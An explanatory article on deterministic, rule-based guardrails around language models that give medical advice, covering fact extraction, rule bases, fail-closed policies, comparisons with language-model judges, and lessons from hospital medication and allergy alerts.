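# Deterministic guardrails around language models in medical and other high-stakes advice

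## What a deterministic guardrail is

Many people now put medical questions to language models, which are programs that write text one small piece at a time. A guardrail is separate software that stands between the model and the person. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, define it as an algorithm that takes in a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risk in it. A guardrail is deterministic when its decision step uses rules written by hand, has no learned part, and always gives the same verdict on the same facts. The main alternative is a learned guardrail, in which a trained classifier or a second language model judges whether an answer is safe.

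### One answer, four stages

A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore knee and asks a chatbot which painkiller to buy. The model suggests ibuprofen. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and weakens clotting, so taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A guardrail with a rule against combining these drugs handles the reply in four stages.

1. Read the text. Software turns the conversation into typed facts: current drug, warfarin; recommended drug, ibuprofen. This step is fact extraction. It has to tell "take ibuprofen" from "avoid ibuprofen", which contain the same drug name.
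2. Apply the rules. A program compares the facts with the rule base, meaning all the rules together with the drug lists, limits and thresholds they refer to. One rule says, roughly, that a reply fails if the patient takes warfarin and the reply recommends a drug on the anti-inflammatory list.
3. Act. The system withholds the reply, rewrites it or adds a warning.
4. Have a person review. A pharmacist reads the question, the model's reply and the rule that fired, and decides what the patient should hear. Withholding a reply and sending the case to a person in this way is escalation.

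Some systems stop after the third stage. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tested one such system for mental-health chatbots. A language model answers sixteen questions about each conversation, such as whether the user shows signs of a crisis. Fixed rules turn those answers into a verdict, and a fixed function uses the verdict to choose whether to let the reply through, append a line referring the user to a professional, or replace the reply with a fallback message.

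### Why the same question can get different answers

At each step a language model computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. A procedure called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. With z for a token's score and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support program with four possible first moves, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so a decoder that samples from them chooses a move other than the top-scoring one in more than a third of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top move's probability to 0.869, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 0.453. If the four moves were drug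 names with the same scores, a chatbot at temperature 1 would name its second choice in about one conversation out of five. The model scores each new token based on the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, so a different drug name can lead to a different dose and different warnings.

At a temperature of zero, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, which should fix the answer but often doesn't. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the last digits of a score, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in 50 trials on SGLang, a program for running language models, the small model Qwen3-8B produced 18 different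 outputs from one prompt under normal settings. A deterministic mode reduced that to one output but slowed the program by about 34% on average. The effect was still present in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described it in both live services and offline tests. The answer can also change because the operator has switched to a new version of the model or the system has retrieved different documents for the question.

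Models' answers are still fairly consistent. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 clinical dilemmas, each a choice between two medically reasonable options, and put each dilemma to each model ten times at temperature 1. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82% of the dilemmas. If that carries over to everyday questions, the patient on warfarin will probably get the same suggestion twice. That suggestion could still be a bad one, since a model could consistently recommend ibuprofen to such patients.

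### What "deterministic" promises

Learned guardrails can be repeatable too. Lyu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with a second guardrail in which the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged each conversation directly against the text of the rules. At temperature zero, this judge gave identical outcomes on all three passes through 294 conversations, but it had no decision step that someone could read and test in advance. Lyu and colleagues could test their rule base on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts before using it, and trace any verdict to a named rule and the facts that triggered it. A developer could not trace the judge's odd verdicts in this way.

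The promise covers the second and third stages of the process but not the first. In the mental-health system, the language model supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts. The other, whether the reply contains the US emergency numbers 988 or 911, comes from an exact text match. When the researchers reran both guardrails at a temperature of 0.7, outcomes changed in 37 of the 294 conversations for the fixed-rule system and in 30 for the judge. The rules always give the same result for the same facts, so all 37 changes came from the model producing different facts for the same conversation.

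Suppose the patient writes "Coumadin", a brand name for warfarin, and the extraction step fails to recognise it. The rule then allows ibuprofen, and will do so every time it receives the same facts. A fail-closed policy, which treats an unknown fact as the more dangerous possibility, helps only if the software marks the fact as unknown, and not if it records a definite but wrong fact, such as that the patient doesn't take warfarin.

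### Fixed rules and learned judges

A learned guardrail is attractive because it can catch dangerous requests without anyone having to list every phrasing. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta trained to sort text into safe and unsafe categories. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a small version of it blocked 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, but also 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. A hand-written list of phrases would be unlikely to block as many of such varied high-risk queries. Still, blocking that many harmless questions is a substantial drawback for a service that mostly receives harmless ones.

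The head-to-head comparison by Lyu and colleagues had mixed results. One of their rules requires certain replies to include a crisis resource. The judge marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911 as needing to add one. Yet the same model answered yes for 54 of those 55 when asked whether the reply contained a crisis resource. The fixed-rule system cannot make that mistake because it searches the text for the digits. The judge did not receive the result of that search. But on the 81 conversations that broke no crisis rule by the clinicians' labels, the fixed-rule system raised a false alarm in 48.1% and the judge in 28.4%. These figures come from one model and one set of prompts, so they are stronger evidence that the two kinds of guardrail fail differently than that either is safer.

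Some designers combine mechanical rules with a language model's judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a mechanical rejection should override a language model's approval, and never the other way round. It also lists three failure modes for which it has no mechanical remedy. The software company Temporal publishes a minimal code example, *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. In it, a language model rates a message "safe", but a pattern match finds an email address in the message and changes the verdict to "block". The log keeps the model's original reasoning. The rule can only make the verdict stricter. Such a system blocks whatever either part blocks, so it produces the false alarms of both.

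### Checks of format and checks of meaning

Many fixed checks test only the format of an output, such as whether a table is valid or the dose field contains a number. Guardrails AI, a toolkit that Dong and colleagues describe, compares an output with a written specification and, if the output doesn't match, prompts the model for a corrected version. A reply that recommends "ibuprofen, 400 mg" to the patient on warfarin would pass such a check.

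*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) calls guardrails that check format structural and those that check content semantic. It also separates hard guardrails, which give a yes or no, from soft ones, which give a probability of error. The paper's own hard guardrail checked a model's English translations of Japanese reports of drug side effects. Software searched the original and the translation for drug names, using an in-house drug dictionary, and for side effects, using MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms. If a drug or side effect appeared in only one of the two texts, the software stopped the report and sent it for correction or human review. This guardrail can check meaning without a learned component because it only compares which drugs and side effects the two texts mention. It still missed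 slightly misspelled drug names because they matched nothing in the dictionaries.

### Before, during and after the model writes

A check can run before the model receives the question. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for poorly resourced clinics that refuses dosing questions this way. The program looks for a word that marks a request together with a word that marks a hazard, because the hazard word alone would reject an ordinary note that a patient has already had 500 mg of an antibiotic. The screen made no errors on 21 test questions, which is too few to say much about its error rate. A more persuasive argument for using code is that a small model asked for a newborn's dose of gentamicin will ordinarily answer, even if its instructions forbid it. A refusal in code works whether or not the model follows its instructions, and it still works if the model is replaced. For the patient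 on warfarin, a check at this point could send every painkiller question to a pharmacist, but it could not catch a suggestion of ibuprofen because the model has not answered yet.

Tools such as Guidance and LMQL, which Dong and colleagues also survey, let a developer restrict what the model can write during generation. For example, the developer could limit the slot for a drug name to painkillers acceptable with warfarin. Ibuprofen then cannot appear in that slot, though it could still appear in any free text around it.

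Checks after generation examine the finished reply, and a developer can add them to any model without changing it. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues argue against relying on these checks, at least for clinical agents, meaning models that query patient records and operate other software. They would build the limits into the system that runs the agent. That system would convert each request into a plan of small steps, with fixed checks before, during and after them. In their example, doctors ask about treatment for a patient whose bowel cancer has a mutation in the KRAS gene. The mutation rules out cetuximab, but a model might still propose it. Software first fetches the mutation and the medication list from the record. The model then drafts its options, a fixed constraint catches the conflict between cetuximab and the mutation, and the system issues a logged warning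 instead of the recommendation.

Their list includes a rule for warfarin that depends on a fact about the patient, which may not appear in the reply. A filter that receives only the reply cannot apply this rule, but a system that must consult the patient's record first can, even if the patient forgets to mention warfarin. The case for building limits into the system gets stronger once a model can act, because screening its final message cannot undo an order it has already placed.

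Because medical guidelines are full of ambiguity and exceptions, Zheng and colleagues propose encoding only the near-certain parts and letting clinicians depart from the rest with a signed reason. They have not built the system. Its checks would also depend on accurate records. An out-of-date medication list would make the warfarin rule fail, as would a misread sentence.

### The medication alert

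A few American hospitals began using computers to run fixed checks on drug orders in the 1970s. The resulting medication alerts are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or recommendations while they work. The checks spread as doctors moved from paper prescriptions to electronic ordering. A 2009 US law sped this up by paying hospitals to adopt electronic records, with drug-interaction checks among the conditions for payment.

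When a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, the ordering system already holds both drugs as coded entries. It looks up the pair in a database of drug interactions and their severity. If it finds a match, a pop-up interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the order, choose another drug, or override the alert and go ahead. If the hospital has made the alert a hard stop, nobody can override it. Zheng and colleagues put the override rate at about 90% for alerts that are not tailored to the patient.

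Hospital medication alerts are the closest precedent for a fixed rule around a chatbot. The rule and the danger are the same, the warning comes before the patient takes the drug, and hospitals have long recorded what clinicians did next. Two differences limit the comparison. Medication alerts check structured orders, so we can learn little from their history about errors in reading text. The orders also come from clinicians, who usually have a reason for choosing ibuprofen and the training to judge whether the warning matters for this patient. A patient at home with a chatbot has no such training, and a pharmacist who reviews the withheld reply is judging a suggestion that no colleague made. Reviewers may reject that kind of suggestion more readily than an order of their own, in which case hospital override rates would overstate how often people approve a chatbot's flagged advice.

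## Turning free text into facts a rule can test

A guardrail around a chatbot has only the text of the conversation to work from, unlike a hospital's medication alert. Suppose the patient with the sore knee writes that they are "on warfrin, 5 a day", and the model replies to avoid ibuprofen and try paracetamol instead. A careful reader would understand that the patient takes warfarin, that the daily amount is 5 of something, probably milligrams but possibly tablets, and that the reply mentions ibuprofen but advises against it.

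Software can look for these facts by matching the text against dictionaries and patterns, by making the model fill in a form, or by asking a language model questions about the text. Misspelled drug names, missing units and negations cause different problems for each method.

### Dictionaries and patterns

The simplest extraction software looks up every word in a list of drug names. It finds doses with regular expressions, which are short formulas describing a pattern of characters, such as a number followed by "mg". In the example, "warfrin" matches nothing, so the software records no current drug. The dose pattern misses "5 a day" because no unit follows the number. "Ibuprofen" does match, and software that looks only for names will record it as a recommendation, even though the reply told the patient to avoid it. The guardrail still allows this good reply, but only because there is no warfarin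 on record for the interaction rule to compare with ibuprofen. If the patient had spelled warfarin correctly, the guardrail would have blocked the reply.

Developers can patch each of these gaps, but every patch fails in some cases. Software can accept near matches such as "warfrin", which is one letter short of "warfarin". But quinine, a malaria drug, is only two letters away from quinidine, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Software can assume milligrams when the unit is missing, but if "5" means five 5 mg tablets, it will record 5 mg instead of 25 mg. It can look for "no", "not" or "avoid" shortly before a drug name to detect advice against the drug, but "there is no need to avoid ibuprofen" contains two of those words and permits ibuprofen.

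Hakim and colleagues tested this kind of matching in their 2024 check on translated side-effect reports. Expert reviewers had already found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127 of 210 translations. In a random sample of 20 cases, the check flagged every drug name the model had invented. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if each case had contained one invented name, a check that misses one name in ten would have had a 12% chance of catching them all.

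The misspellings that got past the check were in translations that also spelled the drug correctly in another sentence. The dictionary ignores the wrong spelling and the correct one matches the original, so the check finds no difference. If a translation used only the wrong spelling, the drug would appear to be missing and the check would catch the error. The error can therefore get through when a text mentions the drug more than once, as longer medical texts often do.

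Matching worked less well for side effects. Many failed to match even in the human translations that served as the standard. Hakim and colleagues suggest that names of side effects contain more ordinary words, which a translator can put in several ways. Drug names are nearly ideal for dictionary matching, unlike symptoms. The check did not cover doses, although reviewers found a wrong dose in 34 of the 210 translations. The translation model was weak by today's standards, so those error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the matching method would have the same limits with text from a better model.

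### Forms that the model fills in

A developer can instead require the model to complete a form along with its reply. The form might have separate fields for the patient's current drugs, drugs the reply recommends, drugs it advises against, the amount of each dose, and the unit of each dose. Software rejects the form unless every field holds an allowed value. Some designs attach such a form to each reply as a "safety card".

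This solves much of the problem in the example. A model choosing from a list of drugs will very probably enter "warfarin" for "warfrin", and the separate fields make the negation clear. The missing unit is harder to handle. If the form requires a unit and offers only milligrams, grams and micrograms, the model has to guess, and a guessed "5 mg" looks exactly like a dose the patient stated. The form therefore needs to include "unknown" as an allowed value.

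A more basic weakness is that the rules test the form, not the reply the patient reads. If the reply recommends ibuprofen but the form lists no recommended drugs, the guardrail passes the reply. Searching the reply for drug names in a dictionary, and flagging any that are missing from the form, would catch this particular mismatch.

Filling in a form can also change what a model recommends. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers asked it to end each answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it chose a less urgent letter than D. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues,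 2026) examined how much the letter format contributes to such results. These researchers didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other models, and gave five of them the same asthma case 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the letter runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in none and Gemini 3 Flash in 6, but all three recommended it in all 25 free-text runs. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. A guardrail that read only the letter would have missed the emergency in most of the letter runs for three of the five models.

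Free text is not necessarily the better source. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave six models the original study's 60 cases, rewritten as a patient might put them. When the models had to answer with a letter, 84.4% of answers fell within the range that the original study's physicians had accepted, compared with 78.7% for free text. Part of the difference arose when two language models converted the free-text answers into letters. The two disagreed on 11.5% of those answers, and they agreed on only 13 of 24 that the researchers picked to include many hard ones.

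Here the fact being extracted from medical advice is its urgency, and some of the disagreement has no correct resolution. On the four emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on something the patient had to check or report. Every free-text answer that counted as too relaxed advised seeing someone the same day, which fits neither "within 24–48 hours" nor "emergency department now". Similarly, if a chatbot told the patient with the sore knee that ibuprofen is fine unless they take a blood thinner, neither yes nor no would be the right value for a "recommends ibuprofen" field. The form needs a value for conditional advice, and somebody has to decide how the rules should handle it.

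### A language model that answers questions about the text

The most flexible method gives the finished conversation to a language model and asks it a fixed list of questions, such as whether the patient takes warfarin and whether the reply recommends an anti-inflammatory drug. This should handle the example best, because the model can recognize the misspelled word, interpret "avoid" correctly, and answer "undetermined" when asked for the unit. However, the model's errors can make the guardrail's facts wrong, and those facts also depend on how the questions are worded.

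The mental-health guardrail of Lyu and colleagues provides the most detailed measurements of this method. The research team drafted its rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them. There are four checks:

- Crisis resources. If the conversation reaches crisis level or concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911.
- Referral. At moderate severity or above, the reply must suggest contacting a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
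- Medication. The reply must not name a medicine and also give a dose or an instruction for taking it.
- Non-reinforcement. If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

Seven of the sixteen facts describe the user's message and nine describe the reply. Four of the seven are crisis signals, which are true or false: an indication of crisis, acute distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about quantities of medication. Two more grade distress and impaired functioning as none, mild, moderate or high, and the last records the context, such as self-harm. Severity then follows from a short formula:

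severity = crisis, if any crisis signal is true; otherwise max(distress, impairment)

Under these rules, a reply that says "take 400 mg of ibuprofen" fails the medication check, but "take 400 mg" passes because it doesn't name the medicine. The clinicians chose to ignore negation when checking for numeric targets, so a reply that calls 1,200 calories a day too low still counts as giving one. This will block some good replies, but it removes the difficult step of distinguishing between recommending a number and arguing against it.

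Lyu and colleagues used a solver called Z3 to prove seven properties of these rules. The solver searches for any combination of facts that would break a property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every conversation the rules could face. They proved, for example, that a conversation about disordered eating below crisis level never triggers the crisis-resource check, an exception that a clinician had asked for. They also tested all valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each check can fire and that each combination leads to exactly one outcome. The clinicians can change a rule and repeat the proofs within seconds.

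The proofs take the facts as given. They also don't cover the list of recognised crisis numbers or the code that searches for them. The crisis-resource check looks for 988 or 911, so it fails a reply that gives a British user the number of the Samaritans, a UK helpline, and would pass one that told someone not to bother calling 988.

### Fixed rules against a judge

The fixed rules and the language-model judge reached the same outcome in 104 of the 294 conversations (35.4%), though this doesn't show which was right when they differed. They disagreed partly because the judge often required replies to add crisis resources they already had. Lyu and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement. Passing the judge's answers on each check through the same outcome function raised agreement to 39.1%, and also removing its mistaken requirements for crisis resources raised it to 41.5%. Having the judge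 write out its reasons first gave 41.2%, but it still required crisis resources in 54 replies that already contained one of the crisis numbers. The rules and the judge agreed on 95.2% of medication verdicts but only 48.6% of crisis-resource verdicts, so most of the disagreement is in checks that depend on judging a person's state of mind.

An audit of the non-reinforcement check also found that the judge was often wrong. The judge reported 106 violations, and one of the researchers examined a random 20 of them. Nineteen of those replies contained neither a numeric target nor any affirmation of the behaviour. The other was a real violation that the fixed rules had missed because the extractor had returned "false" for the question about a numeric target.

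The fixed rules did worse than the judge on ordinary conversations. Among 50 that the researchers sampled as plainly benign, the rules replaced 22 replies and the judge replaced 4. This fits the rules' higher rate of false crisis alarms. When Lyu and colleagues let undetermined facts trigger nothing, only 2 of the 294 outcomes changed, which suggests that the fail-closed policy explains little of either problem. Nearly all the false alarms must therefore come from facts that the extractor reported as definite, or from rules broader than the clinicians' own reading of the messages.

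The extractor does seem to report crises too readily. After the final revision of its questions, it still reported a crisis signal in 30 of the 76 messages for which the clinicians hadn't marked crisis resources as relevant, down from 55 before the revision. But it also reported a signal in fewer of the 18 messages they had marked, 15 instead of 17. The clinicians' markings are themselves a rough standard. The two clinicians disagreed about the relevance of crisis resources for 14 of 94 messages, and in most disputes the reference label is the more experienced clinician's choice.

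Splitting a verdict into facts gives the system some tolerance for error. In the rerun at a temperature of 0.7, at least one fact changed in roughly 130 conversations, but the outcome stayed the same in 71.5% of those, because many facts don't affect the verdict in a given case. However, extraction took 14 seconds per conversation, compared with 4 for the judge, and a person waiting for a reply would notice the delay.

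### A reworded question

Lyu and colleagues also measured the effect of editing the system. Their revision made self-injury a trigger for crisis resources, narrowed the definition of acute distress, and required signs of impairment to be linked to the person's state of mind. They reworded the extractor's questions to match, then ran the old and new versions on 500 prompts they had not used in the design. These came from a benchmark of health questions that sound risky but that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. The old version replaced 30 replies (6.0%), and the new version replaced 80 (16.0%).

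Because the facts and the rules are separate, the researchers could apply each set of rules to each set of facts. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one of 500 outcomes. Applying the old rules to the new facts replaced 74 replies. So the new extraction alone accounted for 44 of the 50 additional replacements, and the new rules added a net 6.

The whole increase came from 56 conversations in which the extractor had trouble processing one reworded question. Its answers in those conversations broke the required format. Software repaired the formatting without changing any answer, and in all 56 the answer on acute distress was "undetermined". The fail-closed policy treated that as a crisis, so the system replaced the reply. In the other 444 conversations, the replacement rate was slightly lower than before, at 5.4% compared with 6.5%.

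The clinicians had narrowed that definition to reduce false alarms, and the change worked on the messages they had labelled. Rerunning the solver after the revision would have found no errors, because the rules were still consistent. Maintainers of such a system have to treat the wording of the questions as part of the rule base and test every change on a large set of real text. The researchers could trace the cause, but this did not restore the replies users had lost.

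### The price of failing closed

A fail-closed policy needs a cautious default for every fact in case the extractor can't determine it. In this system, an undetermined crisis signal counts as present, undetermined distress counts as high, and an undetermined referral in the reply counts as absent. On the 500 prompts, only 56 replies reached the user unchanged. Another 364 gained a line suggesting professional help, 359 of them because the extractor couldn't determine the level of distress or impairment. The remaining 80 were replaced.

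Lyu and colleagues then applied two other policies to the same facts. If undetermined facts trigger nothing, 471 replies pass unchanged, 5 gain the referral line and the system replaces 24. If any undetermined fact sends the conversation to a person, reviewers receive 431 of the 500. The service would then need a clinician for 86% of such conversations and would barely function as a chatbot.

Nobody yet knows whether the cautious policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The 500 prompts have no clinical labels, and Lyu and colleagues write that they have no evidence either way on whether the policy catches crises that the alternatives would miss. The policy began as the programmers' default, and the two clinicians chose to keep it in August 2026 after seeing the measured drawbacks and the alternatives. Some of the drawbacks may be avoidable. The questions didn't specify whether the extractor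 should label a message with no sign of distress "none" or "undetermined". If it often labeled calm messages "undetermined", adding one sentence to the questions might remove many of the referrals. The researchers haven't tested this, and they consider the system unready for deployment.

The effect of failing closed, rather than ignoring undetermined facts, also depends heavily on the conversations. The choice hardly mattered on the 294 mental-health conversations, but it determined the outcome for more than 400 replies to the 500 health prompts. A developer who measured the effect only on the smaller set would have badly underestimated it for the larger one.

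For the painkiller chatbot, failing closed would mean treating every patient whose medicines are unknown as if they took warfarin. Most people who ask about a sore knee don't list their medicines, so most would get a warning or no answer about ibuprofen. Asking patients which medicines they take would be less disruptive than either, and a guardrail that can trigger this question would need to fail closed much less often. Rule authors can also write rules that use only the facts they need. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen matters at any ordinary dose of warfarin, so that rule can ignore the missing unit, although a rule about the maximum dose of warfarin would need it.

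None of this helps when the extractor is wrong but signals no uncertainty. The missed numeric target is one example. Another could occur if a patient mentioned warfarin twenty messages ago and the extractor reads only the latest exchange. Marking a fact as unknown whenever the model assigns similar probabilities to several next words may not catch such errors. When Hakim and colleagues computed a score of this kind for their translations, the clinically accurate ones tended to show more uncertainty. That result comes from one older translation model and may not hold for current extractors, but a developer should check that higher uncertainty goes with more errors before relying on such a score.

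### ChatGPT Health's crisis notice

Researchers have also tested a crisis safeguard in a service with millions of users. ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" notice, with a link to the 988 crisis line, below its reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios in which a person reports suicidal thoughts. Each had one version with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results, and they ran each version 16 times with small changes to the person's race, sex and circumstances. The notice appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the counts for each scenario in their supplement:

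| Scenario | Suicidal thoughts | Notice shown, with test results | Notice shown, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of suicidal thoughts | Active, method in mind | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Active, method in mind | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First-ever thoughts, acute stress | Active, method in mind | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After a job loss | Active, no method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
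| After antidepressants failed | Active, no method | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| While drinking | Active, no method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In the first scenario, adding normal laboratory results removed the notice from every response, although the results are irrelevant to the danger. In the antidepressant scenario, adding results made the notice more frequent.

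The article describes the pattern as inverted, with the notice appearing more reliably for people who had no method in mind. The counts offer little support for that: the notice appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the person had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 where the person had active thoughts but no method, and a single scenario accounts for each total. In their published replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that they found no systematic relationship between the notice and either severity or test results. "Erratic" seems a better description. They ran the five added scenarios on January 27, 2026, more than two weeks after the others, so the service may have changed in between. They also counted only the notice, so a reply without one could still have mentioned a hotline in its text. Every prompt required the letter format that Fraile Navarro and colleagues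 criticise, which may also have affected the notice.

It is unknown whether a fixed rule triggers the notice. The simplest such rule would search the user's message for alarming phrases, but the counts make that unlikely. Adding laboratory results to a message doesn't remove any phrases from it. If the rest of the wording stayed the same, this rule could not have produced 16 notices without the results and none with them. A phrase search of the model's reply could have produced those counts, because the reply changes when the message does, and so could a trained classifier.

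OpenAI mostly describes learned components. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the referral to hotlines is built into the model's behaviour. It also says that separate classifiers block unsafe replies, and that unsafe content usually gets through when a classifier underestimates its severity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a picture of the notice, but mentions automated monitoring only for a different feature, which can alert a friend or relative. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a company spokesperson said that ChatGPT's training covers indirect signs of risk. None of these sources explains what makes the notice appear.

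The finding therefore doesn't count as a failure of deterministic guardrails, but it does show that a notice with fixed wording is only as dependable as whatever decides when to display it. Lyu and colleagues' crisis-resource rule would have required 988 or 911 in the reply to all fourteen versions, because thoughts of self-harm count as a crisis signal with or without a method. But the rule would have fired only when the extractor detected that signal, and the extractor missed 3 of the 18 crisis messages in their own test.

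## What the rules contain and how a rule base goes wrong

The extraction step may correctly record that the patient takes warfarin and that the reply recommends ibuprofen. The guardrail will still pass the reply if nobody has written a rule for that pair, if the rule's drug list leaves out ibuprofen, or if somebody has switched the rule off by mistake. People have to write or buy the rules, decide which conversations they apply to, and maintain them for years.

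### Building a rule

An interaction rule names a pair of drugs or drug groups, gives the combination a severity grade, and usually adds some conditions. In plain logic, the warfarin rule could read:

```
IF   the patient takes warfarin
AND  the reply recommends a drug on the anti-inflammatory list
AND  the route is by mouth or by injection
THEN the reply fails (severity: major)
```

The list spares the author from writing separate rules for ibuprofen, naproxen, diclofenac and the rest. The line about the route exempts skin gels, which put much less of the drug into the blood. This line is easy to get wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from various American hospitals, and a common cause was a list that included routes that don't carry the drug around the body. The severity grade determines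 how strongly the rest of the system reacts, and a hospital can choose to interrupt doctors only for the higher grades.

A dose-ceiling rule needs arithmetic as well as a list. For ibuprofen bought without a prescription, the usual limit is 1,200 mg a day:

```
IF   the reply recommends non-prescription ibuprofen
AND  (amount per dose × doses per day) > 1,200 mg
THEN the reply fails
```

Under a rule that limits the daily dose to 1,200 mg, a reply that suggests 400 mg three times a day passes, and one that suggests it four times a day fails. The rule also wrongly rejects "400 mg every four to six hours, but no more than 1,200 mg a day", because six doses at the shortest interval would total 2,400 mg. The rule's author can fix this by adding a fact for any daily maximum the reply gives, but the extraction step then has to find that fact too.

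Facts about the patient can remove many false flags. Ibuprofen can harm people whose kidneys work poorly, and kidney function declines with age. An author who knows only the patient's age might flag ibuprofen for everyone over 65. A better rule uses the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter, which laboratories calculate from a blood test. It is around 100 in a healthy young adult. With illustrative cut-offs, the rule becomes:

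```
IF   the reply recommends an anti-inflammatory drug by mouth
AND  (eGFR < 60  OR  (eGFR is unknown AND age > 65))
THEN the reply fails
```

| Patient | Rule using age only | Rule using kidney function and age |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, eGFR 85 | Flag | No flag |
| Aged 70, eGFR 40 | Flag | Flag |
| Aged 70, eGFR unknown | Flag | Flag |
| Aged 50, eGFR 40 | No flag | Flag |

The rule that uses the test result avoids a false flag for the first patient and catches a danger for the last. It uses age only when the result is missing. This is a real improvement for a hospital, but a chatbot on someone's phone rarely has a recent blood test, so most of its users get the same answers as they would from the crude rule.

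*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes one team's procedure for writing such rules. Hospital pharmacists draft each rule from guidelines, product information and clinical practice. A committee that also includes physicians, pharmacologists and laboratory specialists then decides what triggers the rule, how serious the alert is, and how the pharmacist should respond. The triggers include a blood potassium threshold of 5 millimoles per litre, a prescription for more than 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin three times a day, and an age over 75.

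### Who compiles the interaction lists

A committee can settle a few hundred rules this way, but not rules for the many thousands of drug pairs that could interact. Commercial publishers supply most of those rules, in databases such as Medi-Span, from Wolters Kluwer, and Multum, which is built into a hospital record system sold by Oracle. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed 69 articles and found that some organisations write their own rules while others buy them. One of the articles recommends combining the two.

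The databases disagree because their editors must judge from limited evidence. For many drug pairs, the only evidence is a few case reports or an inference from how the body breaks down each drug, and some editors list such pairs while others don't. Editors also differ in how they grade severity and in whether they extend a finding about one drug to its whole class.

The products differ in scope too. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that replaced Medi-Span with KIMS POC, a Korean database. The new product was cheaper and was updated weekly instead of monthly, but it covered fewer medicines and had no alerts for duplicate drugs or for conflicts between a drug and a disease. Even with the rule engine working correctly, a doctor who ordered ibuprofen for a patient with kidney disease could have received a disease alert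 from the old database but not from the new one.

Publishers have good reason to list too much rather than too little. If a database omits a pair of drugs and a patient bleeds, the omission is easy to point to, and the publisher may have to defend it in court. The publisher loses nothing by including a pair that hardly ever matters, though thousands of clinicians each lose a few seconds. The publisher also sells the same list to cancer wards and dental clinics, so it can't drop a pair that matters to only a few customers. A hospital can switch off individual entries, but it then takes on the blame for any harm that follows. Chatbot developers who buy such a database should expect to inherit the surplus entries, though incentives alone don't show how many there are.

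### Allergy alerts and stale records

Allergy alerts give some idea of how many false alarms an over-inclusive list and an out-of-date record can produce together. The basic rule flags an order if the drug, or a related drug, is on the patient's allergy list. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

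Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest came from the way the database groups drugs. For example, a recorded allergy to morphine triggers an alert when codeine is ordered, and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim triggers one for furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. More than half of the alerts involved opioids. Itching and nausea were among the most common recorded reactions, and both are ordinary side effects of opioids that can occur without an allergy.

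The allergy records often conflicted with patients' medication histories. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52%, they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts.

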